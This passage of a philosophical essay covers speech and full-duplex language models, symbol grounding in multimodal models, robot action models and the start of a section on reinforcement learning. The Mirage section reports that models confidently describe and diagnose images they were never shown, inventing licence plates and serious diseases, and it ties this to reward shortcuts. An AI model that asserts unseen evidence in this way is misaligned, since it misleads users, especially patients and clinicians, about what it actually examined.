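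Later developers mostly started from a text model to gain its knowledge. Moshi began as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and then trained on 7 million hours of audio. At each step it predicts a piece of text before it predicts the sound. This text, which Défossez and colleagues call an "Inner Monologue", is a transcript of the words Moshi is speaking, aligned with the sound. It contains no private reasoning. In English conversation, about 65% of the text positions hold only padding, because there are more steps than pieces of text to fill them. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) surveys other arrangements. For example, SpeechGPT writes a whole passage of text and then the speech for it, while Mini-Omni produces text and speech in separate channels, with the speech slightly delayed.

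In Alibaba's Omni models, a component called the Thinker writes the text of the reply, and another called the Talker predicts the codes for the sound. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Talker receives the Thinker's text and internal representations of the conversation, so it can adjust rhythm, loudness and emotion to the context. *XBot-Omni* (2026) uses the same type of Talker and describes its two networks, one that follows the speech through time and one that fills in the remaining codes at each step.

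Such a model isn't trained purely by imitation. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists four training stages for the previous generation's Talker. The first two use large collections of speech. The third is preference training on pairs of speech samples instead of written answers, and the last teaches the Talker specific voices.

In a model with a Thinker and a Talker, the Thinker produces every word, so arguments about what the words mean apply mainly to it. But the Talker also affects meaning, since "I promise" in a sarcastic tone isn't a promise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intention has to fix what an utterance means. On that view, the intention behind a spoken sentence would have to involve both networks, but they would presumably deny that either network has intentions. Keshet's argument extends fairly easily to this design, since the sounds come from the same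 kind of learned mapping as the words.

A fourth approach uses continuous vectors instead of codes for the fine detail of sound. *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that next-token prediction is defined as predicting the next item from the previous ones, whether or not the items come from a fixed vocabulary. In that model, a transformer summarises the previous items, and a small diffusion network uses the summary to produce the next vector of sound from noise. *AudioCALM* (2026) works in blocks, removing noise from all the vectors in one block together before moving on to the next.

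Other models combine codes and vectors. The one in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) learns to predict the next four content codes and, by flow matching, the detailed sound. Its loss is the sum of the two errors:

speech loss = loss on content codes + flow-matching loss

To generate speech, the software first samples the codes, and the flow-matching part then fills in the sound. *FireRedAudio* (2026) divides the work more sharply. Its language model produces markers that mean "continue the sound", followed by an end marker that stops it. Each "continue" marker triggers a flow-matching network that generates four vectors. The language model therefore determines how long the speech lasts and supplies the context for it, but never picks a sound from a list.

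The table shows which of the seven features each design has after pre-training.

| Feature of a text-only model | Speech codes alone (AudioLM) | Text and codes in one model (Moshi) | Text part and speech part (Qwen3.5-Omni) | Continuous sound vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformer | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 2. Next-token objective | Yes, for codes | Yes, for text and codes | Yes, for text and codes | For text and markers; sound has a diffusion or flow loss |
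| 3. Human-written training data | No, recordings | In part; also recordings and model-written dialogues | In part; also recordings | In part; also recordings |
| 4. Discrete tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes for output | Not for detailed sound |
| 5. Sampling only in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for tokens; sound training uses random noise |
| 6. Text-only input | No | No | No | Not if the model also listens |
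| 7. Fixed weights in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Moshi comes close to Keshet's description of a language model. Apart from the sound in its input and training data, it differs from a text model mainly in how many tokens it predicts per second. It is unusual because of when it produces those tokens.

### Listening and speaking at once

Moshi is a full-duplex model, so it takes in and produces sound at the same time. Most earlier voice systems took turns with the user, and a separate program detected when the user's turn was over. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI's older products used a very small model, called a turn detector, for this. The system cut the user off if the detector predicted the end of a turn too early, and the reply felt sluggish if the prediction came too late. The large model started only after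 this prediction, so it spoke only when something else prompted it.

OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, has no turn detector between the user and the voice model. OpenAI writes that the model makes "interaction decisions many times per second", including whether to speak, keep listening, interrupt or use a tool. The conversation no longer has built-in turns, but other parts of ChatGPT still need separate messages. Uberti and Malkani describe how a server determines whose turn it is and divides the exchange into messages. A murmured "mm hmm" from the model may not become a separate message.

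OpenAI's launch and engineering posts don't explain what GPT-Live learned to predict. Moshi's public design shows how a next-token predictor can determine when to speak. Each 80-millisecond step contains 17 tokens: one for Moshi's text, eight for Moshi's audio and eight for the user's audio. In training, Moshi predicts all 17. In use, the software samples Moshi's nine tokens and replaces its predictions for the user with tokens that encode what the user actually said. If the software samples all 17, Moshi generates both sides of a conversation, a setup Défossez and colleagues use for testing.

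Moshi's silence is therefore an output too. The sound codes decode to near-silence, while the text stream fills with padding. Speech begins when the software draws a marker that ends the padding and signals that a word follows. Suppose the model gives this marker a probability of 0.001 at each step while the user is in mid-sentence, and 0.3 once the user has finished. During a ten-second sentence, or 125 steps, Moshi would interrupt with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹²⁵, about 12%. After the sentence, it would start within five steps, or 0.4 seconds, with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83%. The random draw determines exactly when Moshi starts, but the network's probabilities make some moments far likelier than others. Developers can also override both by forcing the marker, which Défossez and colleagues report makes Moshi start talking immediately.

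Other full-duplex models work somewhat differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a stream of very short "micro-turns", in which silence and overlap remain part of the model's context. *DiffuPlex* (2026) replaces token-by-token generation with a rolling form of masked diffusion. A model can therefore speak and listen at once without strict next-token prediction.

### How well they time their speech

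The most common test is Full-Duplex-Bench, from 2025. Its first version plays a model recorded or synthetic speech and measures how often the model takes the turn. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), that version has 353 clips in which the user only pauses, 119 in which the user finishes, 200 in which the user interrupts, and 55 that call at most for a backchannel, a brief sound such as "uh-huh" that shows someone is listening. A good model takes the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user pauses.

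*D2* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-Omni-D2, a full-duplex version of one of Alibaba's models, and for a competing model, BayLing-Duplex. The pause figures below come only from the synthetic clips.

| Measure | Qwen3-Omni-D2 | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the turn when the user has finished | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Delay before it does | 0.52 s | 5.57 s |
| Takes the turn after an interruption | 99.5% | 100% |
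| Delay before it does | 0.40 s | 5.19 s |
| Wrongly takes the turn during a pause | 78.7% | 27.8% |

A program that spoke whenever the user went silent would get a perfect score on finished turns and fail on every pause. Qwen3-Omni-D2 comes close to this pattern. BayLing-Duplex is much better at not interrupting during pauses, but it takes more than five seconds to answer. Neither model's results show that it can quickly tell a finished thought from a hesitation, which would be evidence that it follows the conversation and not just the volume.

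Specialised programs can also do part of this job. *TurnBench* (2026) compares how well 14 systems detect interruptions and the ends of turns. The systems range from simple rules to full-duplex models prompted to report these events. The strongest was a predictor called voice activity projection (VAP), which found 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions, with median delays of 0.37 and 0.99 seconds. Hardly anyone would call such a program an agent for this, so good timing alone is weak evidence of agency in a larger model. However, the comparison suits full-duplex models poorly, because they normally act on turn endings without reporting them.

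PersonaPlex, an open model that Nvidia built on Moshi, has a delay of 0.07 seconds when speakers change, compared with 1.3 seconds for Google's Gemini Live, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia releases open model PersonaPlex*. PersonaPlex's delay is shorter than one of Moshi's 80-millisecond steps, so the model almost certainly doesn't wait to hear silence before it speaks. It may anticipate the end of a turn, as people do, or it may sometimes start too early, and the average delay doesn't show which.

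The figures for GPT-Live come mainly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench over the company's earlier model GPT-Realtime-2.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons. GPT-Live-1 therefore seems to be a better conversational partner, but people can prefer a system's timing even if the system has no mind.

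A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests whether a model can tell different sounds apart while it is speaking. *DiffuPlex* describes the benchmark's 498 clips, in which the user interrupts, the user makes a noise to show they are listening, someone talks to a third person, or other speech plays in the background. Only the interruption clearly calls for a new reply, so a model that stopped speaking in all four cases would be reacting to sound without distinguishing between kinds.

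Nearly all of this evidence concerns how a model responds to people. In many tests the user's side is a recording, so nothing the model does can change what the user says next. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) notes that one benchmark replaces the model's earlier replies with reference answers when it scores dialogue quality, which is a form of teacher forcing. *Instruct-FD* (2026) describes a smaller group of tests for behaviour that the model starts while the user is talking, such as proactive interruption, and adds tests of whether a model can follow instructions about when to speak.

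### Does a full-duplex model only react?

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an autonomous agent must be the source of its interactions. They pictured a language model as something that a prompt sets in motion. People often use a looser version of this idea against chatbots, arguing that a language model can't be an agent because it does nothing until somebody asks it something.

Moshi is a counterexample to the looser version. It produces an output every 80 milliseconds whether or not anyone has spoken. Suppose a user stops talking and, after eight seconds, the model breaks the silence, as a person might, by generating the question "Are you still there?" No new message or turn detector triggered the question. The only change in the input was that the silence had lasted longer.

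A sceptic can answer that the software prompts the model 12.5 times a second instead of once per message. The blogger Sean Goedecke similarly writes that models that work in micro-turns are, like every language model, either reading input or producing output, and just switch between the two very quickly, for instance every 200 milliseconds. While the user speaks, they mostly output silence. A thermostat also checks its input constantly and mostly does nothing, so this behaviour alone doesn't show initiative.

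This shows that constant activity isn't enough for agency, but the model may still do more than react. Animals also receive constant input and depend on internal rhythms, and they can still be the source of their actions. The thermostat must lack something else, such as a more flexible relation between what it senses and what it does, or a stake in the temperature.

Barandiaran and Almendros have a better reply, because their condition requires an agent to regulate its interactions by its own norms. Moshi's timing comes from its training, which included 2,000 hours of recorded phone calls. The model can reproduce people's habit of interrupting without itself wanting to say anything. PersonaPlex learned from 1,217 hours of the same collection and about 145,000 synthetic dialogues. Developers can then use instructions to make a model more patient or more talkative. The norm condition is therefore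 as hard to meet as before, although the model now determines when to speak, which an external program used to do.

Text-only chatbots wait for a prompt because of how the chat software is built, not because they predict the next token. A developer could run the model every second and let it answer with an empty message most of the time. Sceptics should therefore drop the argument that a model "only speaks when prompted" for text models as well, and rely on where a model's norms come from.

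Moshi keeps its own speech separate from the user's, which is relevant to Keshet's view, but this is weaker evidence of self-attributed action than it might look. When Défossez and colleagues prepared the phone calls, they randomly picked one of the two callers to be "Moshi" and put the other in the second stream. The model learned to predict both. It can reliably track which sounds come from which side, as a stereo recording does, but its training gave it no reason to treat one side as its own doing. Keshet would need more evidence than this before he spoke of ownership, and people who disagree with him about language models should too.

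Commercial systems make it harder to say what the speaker would be. GPT-Live passes difficult questions to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking while it waits. Uberti and Malkani also report that when a long call exceeds the model's context limit, the system compresses the conversation, loads it into a second running copy of the model, and switches to that copy without a gap in the sound. A user who hears one continuous voice may have been talking to two copies in succession, with a third system supplying answers to difficult questions. Barandiaran and Almendros already doubted that a text model was an individual, and this arrangement gives them more reason for doubt.

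Full-duplex models might show goal-directed agency, a more modest property, in how they hold a conversation. Suppose a developer tells one to stop callers before they read out a full card number. A model that interrupts at the right moment, tries different words when the caller talks over it, and keeps quiet once the danger has passed would be adjusting its timing to achieve an outcome. A recording of a caller can't test this, because it keeps playing whatever the model does.

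## Do images and sound connect a model's words to the world?

A text-only model learns how tokens relate to one another without encountering the things people use them to talk about. Keshet calls this a closed symbolic domain and concludes that such a model has no mechanism for making its words mean anything to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiment about English* and Shanahan's caution about "belief" also depend on what text leaves out. Adding images or sound seems to weaken this premise more than any other.

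Keshet replies that multimodal models remain poorly grounded because they rely mostly on text and make little use of pictures and sound. This is a fault in current models that better training might remove. The claim that text-only models have no mechanism for acquiring meaning is different because, if true, it holds however good those models become.

### The Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

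Keshet draws on two older arguments about computers. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. When people pass in slips of Chinese writing, she looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes them back. Her answers might satisfy a native speaker, but she understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program, because it does only what she does.

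Some critics answered that the computer needs a body, and that putting it in a robot with a camera and motors would connect its symbols to the things they are about. Searle replied that this concedes his point that running a program isn't enough. He also imagined the person inside the robot. Some of the symbols she receives now come from the camera, and some of those she sends out move the robot's arms, but she doesn't know this and still only matches shapes to rules.

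Searle's reply is easy to apply to vision-language models. LLaVA's language model receives a photograph of a dog as lists of numbers, and nothing in the model identifies those numbers as coming from a photograph. But no cell in a person's visual cortex identifies its signals as coming from an eye, and people still see. Showing that one part lacks this information therefore doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. Searle answered this objection in the original Chinese room case by supposing that the person memorised the rulebook and did all the work in her head, so that she was the whole system. That answer works less well for the robot, because memorising rules wouldn't give her a camera or arms.

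In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the related problem of how symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads her to more characters, never to the things they stand for. In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* applies the problem to ChatGPT on the grounds that ChatGPT learned only from words, which is no longer true of the models behind it.

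Harnad proposed building the basic symbols on sensory representations. Some of these representations would preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and others would pick out the features that distinguish one category from another. Other words can then be learned from the basic ones, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad expected neural networks to produce the sensory representations, and an image encoder is close to what he had in mind. His argument therefore gives Keshet much less support against a multimodal model than against a text-only one.

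Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test, from 2020, is a thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut and probably doesn't know that the signals stand for anything.

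Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they suppose that the castaways might never notice the switch. Even so, the octopus's messages may seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the text messages two people send each other. If the cable had also carried photographs, the octopus could have learned which messages go with pictures of coconuts. Their argument would then no longer rule out that it had learned part of what "coconut" means. Searle's Chinese room argument would still rule this out, because for him a photograph sent over a cable is just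 another signal.

### Reference and sensory association

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the assumption that a model's words get their connection to the world from pictures. They ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation, and they call this the vector grounding problem. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations:

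- referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "Paris" to the city
- sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system
- relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried"
- communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to agree on what they are talking about
- epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a medical database

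Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another. If a model links "dog" to a vector for a picture of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the picture vector about dogs. If it is about dogs because it resembles a dog in some way, then that resemblance, rather than the link between word and picture, connects the system to the world.

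They illustrate this with an imaginary implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes. Millions of people wear one from birth. Developers cut the recordings into clips of perhaps five seconds and train a network to predict each clip from the earlier ones. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the motor commands for kicking, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require.

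But the network would learn by predicting the next item in a record of other people's interactions with the world, just as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory association doesn't guarantee reference, and that a model without it might still refer. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree. They place text-only models near one end of a scale, the imaginary network near the other, and vision-language models in between.

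Their own account of reference combines two conditions from widely held theories of mental representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only for a system that uses it to find out about fires.

The other, historical condition is that evolution or learning selected the state because it carried that information. This gives the state a function that it can fail to perform. For example, cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges. When an illusion makes them respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

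A text-only model can meet the information condition indirectly. People write "it's raining" partly because of rain, so text carries information about rain. Much human knowledge is indirect too, since most people know about quarks and ancient cities only from books and teachers. But a text-only model gets all its information about the world indirectly.

Feedback can satisfy the historical condition. Suppose developers train a chatbot on human preferences and reward factual accuracy. Whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true depends on Australia, not on how often those words occur together. If training preserves a state because it carries information about Australia's capital and so helps the model answer correctly, the state acquires the function of tracking which city is the capital. When the model answers "Sydney", that state may be misrepresenting Australia. On this account,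 even a model that often makes things up can refer to the world, because its states still have the function of tracking facts when they fail to do so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token prediction can achieve the same in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can save capacity by representing the situation and predicting from that instead of memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to track a game board from lists of moves. They expect this to be rarer in open-ended text, where no fixed rules determine what can come next.

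Coelho Mollo and Millière's account gives little support to the idea that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, is connected to the world. CLIP's states carry information about dogs, because dogs cause both photographs of dogs and captions that mention them. But training rewarded CLIP only for correct matches, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in this task that clearly gives its states the function of tracking dogs.

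This seems inconsistent with their view of Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves. If that network came to represent the board because doing so helped it predict moves, CLIP may have come to represent dogs because doing so helped it match images to captions. They could reply that matching allows cruder shortcuts. If only one caption in the batch mentions a lawn, for instance, a green background may be enough to identify it. But such shortcuts work less well when the captions are similar, so at most this makes CLIP a weaker case than Othello-GPT.

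Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a model such as LLaVA gains no new reference from its image encoder, because its language model stays frozen. But LLaVA's developers did train the language model on questions about pictures in the second stage of training. If the right answer depends on whether there is a dog in the picture, this training might select for states that track dogs. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning, learning from pictures could then add to what the model's words refer to.

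### Can feedback settle what a model's words are about?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too minor a stage of training to give a model intentionality, since base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's output is doesn't determine whether it has meaning. A complicated machine can produce remarkable output without having any states that represent its surroundings, which even a simple animal can have.

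The reply is reasonable, but a more serious problem is that raters reward answers they believe to be true, so training favours any mistake that most of them share. The states that training selects might then have the function of tracking what raters will approve of, and facts about Australia would matter only because raters usually know them. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that developers explicitly ask for accuracy, but even if accuracy is the developers' aim, the training procedure measures approval. The objection is weaker where a program checks the answers, as it can in arithmetic, because approval then doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

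The historical condition also has a strange consequence, which its proponents accept. Suppose an untrained network by chance received the same weights as a trained chatbot. It would compute the same probabilities for every input, but its states would be about nothing, because training hadn't selected them for anything. So no test of a finished network's behaviour or internal activity could prove that it refers to the world. Anyone who agrees with Shanahan that the finished model matters more than its origin will find this hard to accept.

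The account is still disputed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A reader commenting on a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, then even these controllers have it, and it is a modest achievement.

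Coelho Mollo and Millière largely agree that their standard for meaning is modest. They don't claim that language models understand anything, and they call meaning "intrinsic" only in the sense that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. Keshet requires that a state mean something to the subject who has it. He argues that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning. A cell that detects edges meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard but not Keshet's, because nothing means anything to a single cell.

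So even if their account is correct, a language model might still lack the intrinsic intentionality that Keshet requires for responsibility. But the account undermines one of his reasons for denying that models have it. If text carries information about the world and training can select for states that track it, a text-only model isn't confined to relations among tokens.

### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

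For multimodal models, Keshet relies on experiments. In *Mirage*, one of the studies he cites, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without supplying any. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted an answer as a mirage if it described the missing picture without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the description was an assumption.

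All the models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind developers often use in tests raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

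Asadi and colleagues then removed the pictures and videos from six standard benchmarks. On average, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their original scores. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

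The X-ray result is mainly about the benchmark, whose wording evidently gives away many of the answers. It shows that a high score and a convincing description of a lung are poor evidence that a model has used the X-ray, but not that a multimodal model fails to use an X-ray when it has one.

Models seem to do more than pick the most likely option when a picture is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without pictures, but told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. It did worse on all three benchmarks than when the prompt didn't mention the missing picture. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it scored lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as though it had a picture, and reasons more cautiously when it is told that it has none.

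They suspect that the training objective is partly to blame. A model trained to answer questions about pictures gets the same reward for a right answer whether or not it uses the picture, so it can learn to ignore the picture when the question's wording is enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a similar shortcut in their graph experiment, where training also rewarded a right answer that the model had reached in the wrong way.

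To compare models more fairly, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows the results for two of the models. The scores without pictures come from the paper's counts of correct answers. MedXpertQA-MM is a medical test, and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images.

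| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, remaining questions only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% | 25% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% | 20% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 20% |
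| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% | 20% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without pictures, and adding pictures raised its score by 36.7 points. This is an exception to Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and benchmark, the score without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them.

The fourth column matters most for Keshet's argument because it covers only questions that all three models had failed without the pictures. With the pictures, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro answered about 70% of these questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, far more than guessing would achieve, which is hard to explain unless they used the pictures. On MicroVQA, their scores were close to chance. The remaining questions there may simply be harder, but the scores give no evidence that the models could read the microscope images needed to answer them.

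The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Keshet draws from it. Leading models of 2025 often answered without using an image, and neither their scores nor their explanations showed when they had done so. But the models also used images successfully on many questions, and Asadi and colleagues state that they are not claiming models never use images.

Keshet makes the same claim about neglected sound, but this study used only images and video frames, so it can't support that part. A comparable test for sound would play a speech-language model the same words in a cheerful voice and a tearful one, and ask each time how the speaker feels. If the answer stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the tone of voice.

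### Does ignoring a picture show that words aren't grounded?

Failing to use evidence on one occasion doesn't make a person's words lose their meaning. Suppose a radiologist reads a patient's history, expects pneumonia, and writes "pneumonia in the left lung" without looking properly at the X-ray. Her report may be false, but it is still about the patient's lung, and "pneumonia" still refers to pneumonia.

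Keshet could answer that the radiologist's words got their meaning from other occasions, when she did look. This is a good answer, but the same may be true of a model. The MMMU-Pro results show that models sometimes use pictures, so their failures to do so at other times don't prove that their words have no connection to what pictures show. This neglect would support Keshet only if it were so general that pictures had almost no influence on what the model learned or on what it produces.

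The reason a model describes a missing picture also matters. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect mirage-related answers from the internal activity of two open vision-language models while a picture was present. The results across three benchmarks suggest two different faults, behaving as though the model had visual content that the picture doesn't support and answering from patterns in text without engaging its visual representations.

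The second fault fits Keshet's description, but the first is more like an illusion. If a state that normally carries information about dogs becomes active when there is no dog in the picture, it may be misrepresenting the picture, as edge-detecting cells do in an optical illusion. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, only a state that is about something can misrepresent it, so this kind of error would be compatible with grounding and might even depend on it.

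Using a picture isn't necessary for grounding in Keshet's sense on any given occasion, and it isn't sufficient either. A program that sorts photographs by average brightness makes full use of every picture, but "bright" needn't mean anything to it. Even if engineers eliminated mirages, Keshet would presumably still deny that models had intrinsic intentionality, which suggests that their neglect of pictures isn't his real reason.

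### What models recover from text alone

Other experiments suggest that text is less closed than Keshet assumes. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several in which the internal structure of a text-only model matches the structure of something outside language. Researchers used language models' representations of cities and countries to estimate the cities' coordinates and to predict whether two countries share a border, both more accurately than chance. The results were better with larger models.

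In another experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with the numbers computers use for their red, green and blue components. GPT-3 could then give roughly the right numbers for other colour names. Its colour words were related to one another much as the colours are. In a broader comparison, Jiaang Li and colleagues found structural similarities between 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models. The two groups learned from different kinds of data, so the similarities most likely come from the world that both kinds of data describe.

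Similar structure doesn't determine what a word refers to. If each compass word named the direction a quarter-turn clockwise from its usual one, north would still be opposite south and east opposite west, so a model that knew only these relations couldn't tell which directions the words named. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same point on a much larger scale with English*. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that many coherent networks of representations are possible, and that something outside the network must determine which one fits our world.

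But a little extra information may be enough. Patel and Pavlick also gave GPT-3 simple grids drawn in text characters, with a few examples of which positions counted as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply the words to new grids, including some with all the directions rotated. Once a few examples had shown how some words matched positions, it could work out much of the rest from relations it had learned from text. Captioned pictures could do something similar for a much larger vocabulary. If so, they don't need to teach a model what each word means, and the model may learn more from them than the amount of visual training suggests.

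Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support recognisable reasoning, can share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. For example, researchers could read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

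Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models have beliefs and desires. They think these also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. A model could therefore represent the world without being an agent with beliefs and desires.

### Models that output movements

The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and his colleagues think that acting in the world matters more than extra senses. An animal learns about its surroundings by doing things that keep it alive and finding out what happens. A model trained on more kinds of recordings gets more data but still receives it passively. A child who pushes a cup off a table finds out what her push does, while a model trained on videos of falling cups learns only which events tend to follow which in other people's recordings.

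A language model can help control a robot without learning from what the robot does. SayCan's language model helped a robot choose what to do, but its developers never trained it on whether the robot's actions succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body did not help the model's words refer to things in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output movements. Early examples include Google's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA. They also mention newer systems, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's movements and the position of its body. In their view, training can select some of these models' states because those states help the robot produce the intended result.

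RT-2 moves a robot arm by predicting tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the view that next-token prediction excludes action. It divides each part of a movement, such as how far to move the gripper sideways, into 256 steps and outputs the number of a step as a token. It learned to do this by predicting tokens, partly from recordings of people operating robots, so its training objective has the same form as a chatbot's.

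This also means its training rewarded it for matching people's movements, not for picking up the cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that representing the cup's position is an efficient way to predict how a person would reach for it. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would give CLIP's states the function of tracking dogs. To treat robots as clearly different, they need cases where the robot tries a movement during training and learns from its success or failure.

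When such a robot is in use, though, its movements affect its later input, because it receives a new picture after each one. If someone moves the cup, a well-trained model's next tokens direct the arm to the new position. The system changes what it does to reach the same outcome, which is goal-directed agency on a small scale. It would have this capacity even if it had been trained only by next-token prediction on recordings.

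Such a robot also has sensorimotor interaction with the world, which Keshet emphasises that text-only models lack. He could still use Searle's reply and say that the cup means nothing to the robot, however reliably the robot picks it up. That may be true, but the argument would no longer depend on the model being confined to a closed world of symbols.

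## What does reinforcement learning change in a reasoning model?

Reasoning models learn from their own attempts, usually written answers to problems, unlike a robot that learns only from recordings of people. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

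Reinforcement learning is a hard case for the view that a language model learns to predict existing text. Keshet applies that view to reasoning models, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on it being true after pre-training as well as during it.

### Two objectives

In pre-training, the algorithm lowers

loss = −Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens of a text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it raises

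expected reward = Σ P(answer | question) × reward(answer)

where the sum runs over every answer the model could write. Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6, and it gives "102" a probability of 0.2, "112" a probability of 0.5 and "96" a probability of 0.3. If only the correct answer, 102, earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is simply the probability that the model gets the question right.

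The two objectives can conflict. If a textbook in the training data misprints the product as 112, next-token training makes "112" more likely, whereas a reward based on the real product makes it less likely. Next-token training also penalises a correct solution for being worded differently from the text, but a program that checks only the final number accepts any wording.

The training algorithm has to estimate the expected reward from a sample of the model's own answers, because there are too many possible answers to list.

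### One step of group-relative training

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever produces the outputs.) The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others in the group:

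advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

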